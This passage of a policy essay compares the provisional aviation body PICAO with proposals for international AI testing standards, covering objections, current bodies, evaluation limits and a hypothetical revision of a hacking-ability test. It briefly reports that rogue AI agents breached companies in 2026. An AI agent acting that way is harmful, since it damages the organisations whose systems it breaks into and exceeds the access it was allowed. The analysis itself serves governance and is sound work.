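| Notice of national differences | April 1947, Article 38 of the Chicago Convention | No |
| Right to refuse certificates below an international minimum | April 1947, Article 33 | No |
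| Common rules for investigating accidents | Draft in 1944, ICAO annex by 1953 | Only as a draft to revise |
| National ratings of foreign regulators | 1992, in the United States | No |
| Compulsory international audits | 1999 | No |

ICAO's drafting process has also changed since PICAO. PICAO's Technical Divisions consisted of specialists sent by governments. Governments may also recommend the experts on today's ICAO panels, but Heffernan and Schwartz write that these experts do not represent any state's interests. An AI body that wanted independent experts would be copying today's ICAO rather than PICAO.

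The Chicago Convention lets countries refuse to recognize substandard certificates, a sanction PICAO's members did not have. China's aviation law, which Trager and colleagues quote, recognizes foreign licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. This right of refusal is the closest thing in the Convention to the trade limits in the AI proposals, but it gets little attention in them.

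Huang credits the notice of differences with the near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards, because it let states see who was deviating. That is probably only part of the explanation. Heffernan and Schwartz point out that a country that reports a difference also risks having other states eventually refuse approvals to its airlines. ICAO also started auditing its members half a century later, which it would have had much less reason to do if visibility had been enough.

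None of these proposals discusses PICAO when it sets out what AI governance could take from ICAO. Heffernan and Schwartz come closest by quoting the Chicago Conference's aim "to set up an interim council", but they then move directly to the Convention and ICAO. They also wrongly date the conference to September 1944.

PICAO had no audits or sanctions, but its history is relevant to how a body with those powers could start. Trager and colleagues recommend that governments agree on the structure of the new system within six months of a summit and develop the standards separately. Governments brought the Interim Agreement into force about as quickly, while the technical rules were still drafts. The proposal does not use this example.

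### Objections and replies

Most of the published objections come from people who also support some version of the idea.

**Standards take too long.** Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting is usually slow and that AI is changing fast. The training threshold in the certification proposal illustrates the problem. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of calculations, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Heim and Koessler to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. At ICAO, governments wait four months after the Council's vote before a standard takes effect, on top of the time that experts need to draft it. (The Council now has 40 members, according to Gibertini (2026), in *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*.)

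Ho and colleagues reply that the new organization could work with faster expert bodies, and that smaller groups of states could deal with urgent risks first. The World Internet Conference suggests regular reviews of standards and mutual recognition of test results. A small technical body could change a number in a standard faster than a council of 40 governments, but the governments would be agreeing in advance to rules they had not seen. PICAO's members did this, and it was easier for them because the recommendations were advisory.

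*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls the comparison with aviation imperfect, partly because people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

Governments also argued for years about airworthiness standards, but they could measure a disputed rate of climb in feet per minute. AI experts disagree about how to test a system as well as what result it should need to pass.

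Trager and colleagues would begin only once there was enough agreement on minimum standards. They think some useful tests are possible without much technical knowledge, such as checking whether a system will give instructions for terrorism. Certifying the regulator instead of the model helps less than it might seem, because the auditor still has to judge whether the regulator's tests are any good.

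Trager and colleagues argue that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have compatible interests in aviation and nuclear power but diverging interests in AI regulation. Some members might use the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) to learn what their rivals' companies can do. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI countries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, or starting with a small group. They add that all five permanent members want to prevent a global catastrophe.

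The contrast with aviation is somewhat oversimplified, because the Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970. ICAO's history shows that a standards body can last for decades without one of the great powers. That precedent is less reassuring for AI, because a dangerous model developed outside the system could still cause harm inside it.

**Inspectors could leak secrets.** People who write good standards for the most advanced models may need to know how companies build them, and that knowledge could reach competitors or hostile governments. Under the certification scheme, each country's own regulator would inspect its companies, so the IAIO would see less. To protect what the IAIO does see, Trager and colleagues suggest the IAEA's methods for handling intelligence, such as confidentiality agreements and briefing only a few officials. The IAIO could also consider a standard that a country recommended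 without giving its technical reasons. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to solve the problem fully.

Radio aids in 1946 were different in this respect, because the United States wanted foreign governments to examine its equipment and adopt it.

**Software is hard to stop at a border.** An airliner needs a runway and permission to land, but someone can copy a model across a border in minutes. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to develop further. This is probably the most serious objection to the certification scheme, which relies on trade limits to put pressure on governments. Ho and colleagues add that billions of people already use AI, which makes it hard to decide which systems an international body should control. They would concentrate on advanced systems that pose global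 risks, but admit that these are hard to separate from the rest.

**The proposals disagree about whether AI standards need a treaty.** Microsoft writes that formal treaties had a better chance when ICAO began, and that overlapping formal and informal bodies now do much of the work of international governance. Trager and colleagues argue that their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would not need a treaty, because countries would enforce its standards through import rules. Huang disagrees, arguing that expert bodies "can recommend but cannot compel". The Völkerrechtsblog article therefore proposes a binding framework treaty, with more specific obligations added as governments agree on them.

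Aviation gives each side some support. The FAA restricted Mexico's airlines through a national programme, without an order from ICAO. But it judged Mexico against standards that ICAO had adopted under a treaty Mexico joined in 1946.

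## Do the conditions that helped the provisional organization exist for AI?

Some of these conditions exist for AI, but no AI body has all of them. In July 2026 China and other governments signed a treaty to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States belongs to a separate network of ten members that develops methods for testing AI but has no treaty. Governments also have a weaker practical reason to agree on common rules for AI than they had for aviation. It is also harder to test whether an AI model is safe than whether an aircraft can climb.

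### The bodies at work in late 2026

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* says the coordinator supports the members and helps guide their work on shared methods. The network seems to have no secretariat of its own. The World Internet Conference notes that the United States, which promoted the network, also tests frontier models jointly with other countries.

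In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first common guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests of language models, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The members plan to turn next to AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

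The World AI Cooperation Organization has a firmer legal basis. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai and reports that 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members and had become the first to ratify, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The two sets of signatures total 37, so either another country signed later or the first figure left out China.

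Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, finds that the agreement limits the organization to civilian AI. Its functions include aligning technical standards, providing training, and running a platform to match supply and demand among members. Technical standards may not be its first priority, since China's foreign ministry said in November that the organization would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

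The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write voluntary standards for industry. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, lists their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, among the bodies developing AI standards. In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the ITU issued a joint statement on AI in Seoul. They promised, among other things, to consider the social side of the technology and the links between standards and human rights, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). American and Chinese standards bodies both belong to ISO and IEC, which is an advantage over the newer organizations.

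### A treaty, earlier texts and a host

When PICAO began, its members had already agreed on the text of the treaty that would replace it with ICAO. The closest AI equivalent is the Shanghai agreement, but this creates a permanent organization with no provisional one to do technical work in the meantime. The network is already doing technical work, but it has no treaty and no permanent body to hand the work to.

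Another AI treaty, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, has existed since 2024. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists signatories outside Europe, including Canada and Japan. The European Union signed the treaty on 5 September 2024 and ratified it twenty months later, on 15 May 2026. The United States took just as long to ratify the Chicago Convention after signing it. But the AI treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so technical tests would be out of place in it.

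Experts would have earlier texts to revise. The network built its guidance on a draft from the American standards agency NIST, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluators to show that their results are valid and reproducible. These texts are much newer than ICAN's annexes, which governments had used for about twenty years. They also mostly cover how to run a test, whereas the Chicago draft on airworthiness set a minimum rate of climb. Governments have not agreed on a comparable threshold for AI, such as a level of hacking ability at which a developer must add safeguards. The network has also deferred guidance on how to interpret test results.

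Britain and China are willing to do at least part of what Canada did for PICAO. Britain coordinates the network. China offered to host the new organization in Shanghai and was stepping up preparations by June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Money and office space are therefore probably the easiest of PICAO's conditions to reproduce. Finding a host that everyone accepts is harder. Delegates liked Canada partly because it was important in aviation without being one of the largest powers. Britain fits that description in AI better than China does.

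### Membership and the need for common rules

The United States, the strongest aviation power, was a member of PICAO from the first day. It is also a member of the network, although NIST (2026) writes that its AI centre, CAISI, will "advocate for U.S. interests" there as well as for sound measurement. China is not a member. The Chinese accounts of the two signings in July do not mention the United States, and none of the founding members they name belongs to the network.

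PICAO worked without the Soviet Union, but China's absence would matter more to an AI standards body. Chinese companies publish capable models that people in other countries can download, so a testing standard that Chinese developers ignore would not cover many of the models in use.

AI also lacks the daily pressure to cooperate that mismatched radios and flight rules put on aviation officials. The Völkerrechtsblog article argues for an international organization on the grounds that people in Nairobi can use a model from Silicon Valley within seconds. But companies can manage without such an organization, because the model works in Kenya whether or not the American and Kenyan governments agree on how to test it.

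AI companies face some costs when national rules conflict, as an airline does when its aircraft has to pass a second inspection. But they have a weaker safety incentive to follow a common standard. An airline that ignored the rules of the air endangered its own passengers and aircraft, while a developer that skips testing its model for hacking ability mostly endangers other people.

### What a trial can show

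Delegates at the radio demonstrations of 1946 could at least see whether a needle led the pilot to the runway, although the demonstrations were not neutral comparisons. AI evaluators can also show that a model has an ability, by getting it to complete a task. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because the model might succeed with better instructions, more attempts or better tools.

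Evaluators try to address this through what the network calls capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance before measuring it. The network warns that evaluators who skip this step may badly misjudge what a model can do. Evaluators also want to test whole AI systems, including the tools and software around a model, but AISI wrote in February 2026 that the field had not settled on how to do that.

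Recent commentary is also sceptical of AI evaluation. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, raises doubts about the science and the independence of outside evaluators. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. Companies have promised evaluators more access, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the results are useful.

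None of this rules out a standard. ICAO adopted an airworthiness annex while its members still disagreed about performance. For AI, governments could probably agree soonest on definitions, methods and reporting, but these would not determine whether a government should allow a release.

### Could a provisional body start before a treaty?

The first argument for starting early is that treaties are slow. The High Seas Treaty, on protecting the ocean outside national waters, opened for signature on 20 September 2023 and took effect on 17 January 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. That took 850 days, compared with 848 for the Chicago Convention. An AI treaty that moved at the same pace would take effect after developers had replaced the models its negotiators had in mind, and the negotiations would add to the delay.

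An advisory body needs much less than one that can bind governments. Governments accepted the Interim Agreement within six months, partly because PICAO could only advise them. If AI experts wrote advisory tests now, governments could try them, find the mistakes, and have usable tests ready for a later treaty.

Governments still use interim arrangements of this kind. In March 2026, 67 members of the World Trade Organization, which together account for about 70 per cent of world trade, declared that they intended to apply an agreement on electronic commerce before it formally entered into force, according to eTrade for all. The agreement will take effect after 45 acceptances, according to the declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

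The main objection is that PICAO was quick because it only had to carry out an existing agreement, and that an AI body without one would spend its first year or two negotiating it. The e-commerce case also illustrates this, since governments had finished negotiating that text in 2024 and knew what they were applying early. Similarly, by the time PICAO's members left Chicago, they had agreed on its seat, committees and voting rules, elected its first Council, given it twelve draft annexes, and decided what would succeed it.

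PICAO's record strongly supports this objection. Governments had not agreed on commercial rights at Chicago, and PICAO failed to get agreement on them afterwards, even though it had the same members, offices and leaders that produced the technical recommendations. The AI network's record also supports the objection. The network took about twenty months from its founding to complete guidance on one kind of test, while PICAO had recommendations on about ten subjects within a year. The comparison is a bit unfair because the network lacked the large secretariat and 188 pages of drafts that governments gave PICAO at Chicago or soon after, but that difference also supports the objection.

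Technical work does not have to wait for a political settlement, and the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. Experts at Chicago wrote their drafts during the commercial dispute, and governments later divided up the weather ships in eight days, a subject Chicago had not settled.

An AI body could reasonably start work on advisory testing methods before a treaty, as the network has already done. PICAO's history gives little reason to expect governments to apply the body's texts as quickly, or experts to settle a question on which their governments disagree. A short political agreement beforehand would help a lot, even if it only set out which governments would try the tests and who would maintain them later.

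### An illustration: revising a test for hacking ability

Suppose that 20 governments, including the United States and China, set up an interim AI council under PICAO's rules and ask it to revise a draft standard for testing whether a model can break into computer systems. Its experts would start from the network's guidance and from the voluntary American framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalized that framework in August 2026.

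| PICAO's step | Would it work here? |
|---|---|
| Governments study and comment on a draft | Yes, if the draft leaves out the test questions |
| Experts revise it in one session | Yes for the method; agreeing on a pass mark would be harder |
| A committee of state representatives reviews it | Only if the members understand the science |
| The council approves it by 11 votes | Yes, but the votes might not include the United States or China |
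| Governments apply it "as rapidly as possible" | Doubtful without outside checks |
| Experts meet again ten to twelve months later | Too late for the test questions |
| The permanent body adopts it | No, because nobody has named one |

The first difficulty is circulating the draft. PICAO could send governments a complete text, but the AI experts could not safely publish all their test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training may score higher than it deserves, and some questions could help criminals. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, asks evaluators to give enough detail for others to understand and trust their results. AISI's summary of the Canadian position adds that they should hold back sensitive material, such as data on hacking. The council would therefore have to send out the method and trust someone to keep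 the questions, though Washington and Beijing would probably not trust the same person.

Then the experts have to decide what instructions to give the model and how many attempts to allow it. Suppose the test has 50 hacking tasks, and the draft calls for extra safeguards if a model completes at least half of them. One government's evaluators use standard instructions and allow one attempt at each task, and the model completes 10. Another government's evaluators improve the instructions and allow ten attempts at each task, and the same model completes 30. Only the second government would require the safeguards.

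The experts could make scores comparable by fixing the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, but a fixed procedure may suit one model much better than another. The network recommends always using the same scoring criteria, but allowing prompts to vary when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Models have no close equivalent to the known full-power setting used in an aircraft's climb test.

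For a real check at the review stage, the council would need technically qualified reviewers, which ICAO had from 1949 but PICAO often lacked.

Eleven governments could vote to approve the text even if the United States or China objected. PICAO could tolerate this rule because a dissatisfied member could apply a recommendation slowly, and most recommendations were still useful if one country lagged behind. But the hacking test would lose much of its value if either country rejected it, because the most important developers are in those two countries.

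PICAO's methods would work worst at the application stage, because PICAO did not inspect anyone. A developer could test its own model with little effort and report a reassuringly low score, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the score reflected the model's ability or poor testing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, proposes a partial remedy. It calls on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators who control their own reports, and whose organizations do not belong to those companies or accept payment that depends on the findings. The interim council could include these conditions in its standard, but under PICAO's rules it could not enforce them.

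The last step fails unless the members choose a successor at the start. ISO and IEC might be the least controversial choice, since American and Chinese bodies take part in both. The World AI Cooperation Organization already has technical standards among its functions, but it is in Shanghai, and the United States would be unlikely to hand it work on hacking.

### How much faster AI changes

Even if every step worked, PICAO's procedure would take almost six months at its fastest. Governments would have the draft for 90 days, the notice period the Interim Assembly suggested. Judging by the airworthiness text of 1946, the experts would then need about 27 days, and the committee and council up to 55. The total of 172 days doesn't include the time governments would need to change their own rules.

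This was quick for aviation, where airlines kept aircraft for many years and a climb test written in 1946 was still useful several years later. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and each new model can make a test too easy. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models all score so well that it no longer separates them. The network tells evaluators of frontier models to watch for this in particular.

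In the summer of 2026, AI agents were already causing the kind of harm that a testing standard should help to prevent, while the network was still planning its guidance on them. The network's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 24 July 2026, left the special problems of testing agents to other documents. Eleven days later, Stanciuc wrote that rogue agents had breached companies only weeks before the White House finalized its hacking tests.

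Because AI is software, governments could apply a revised test much faster than PICAO's members could apply a revised radio standard. Much of the delay in aviation came from the cost of changing equipment, and a new runway or landing system can take years to build. Evaluators can receive a new set of questions in minutes and start running them as soon as they have access to the model and enough computing power.

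The council in the illustration could use this by separating the test method from the test questions. Rules on defining what a test measures, recording how evaluators ran it and reporting the results might last several years. The experts could replace the questions whenever they became too easy for the models, without waiting for another vote, a freedom that PICAO's Technical Divisions did not have.
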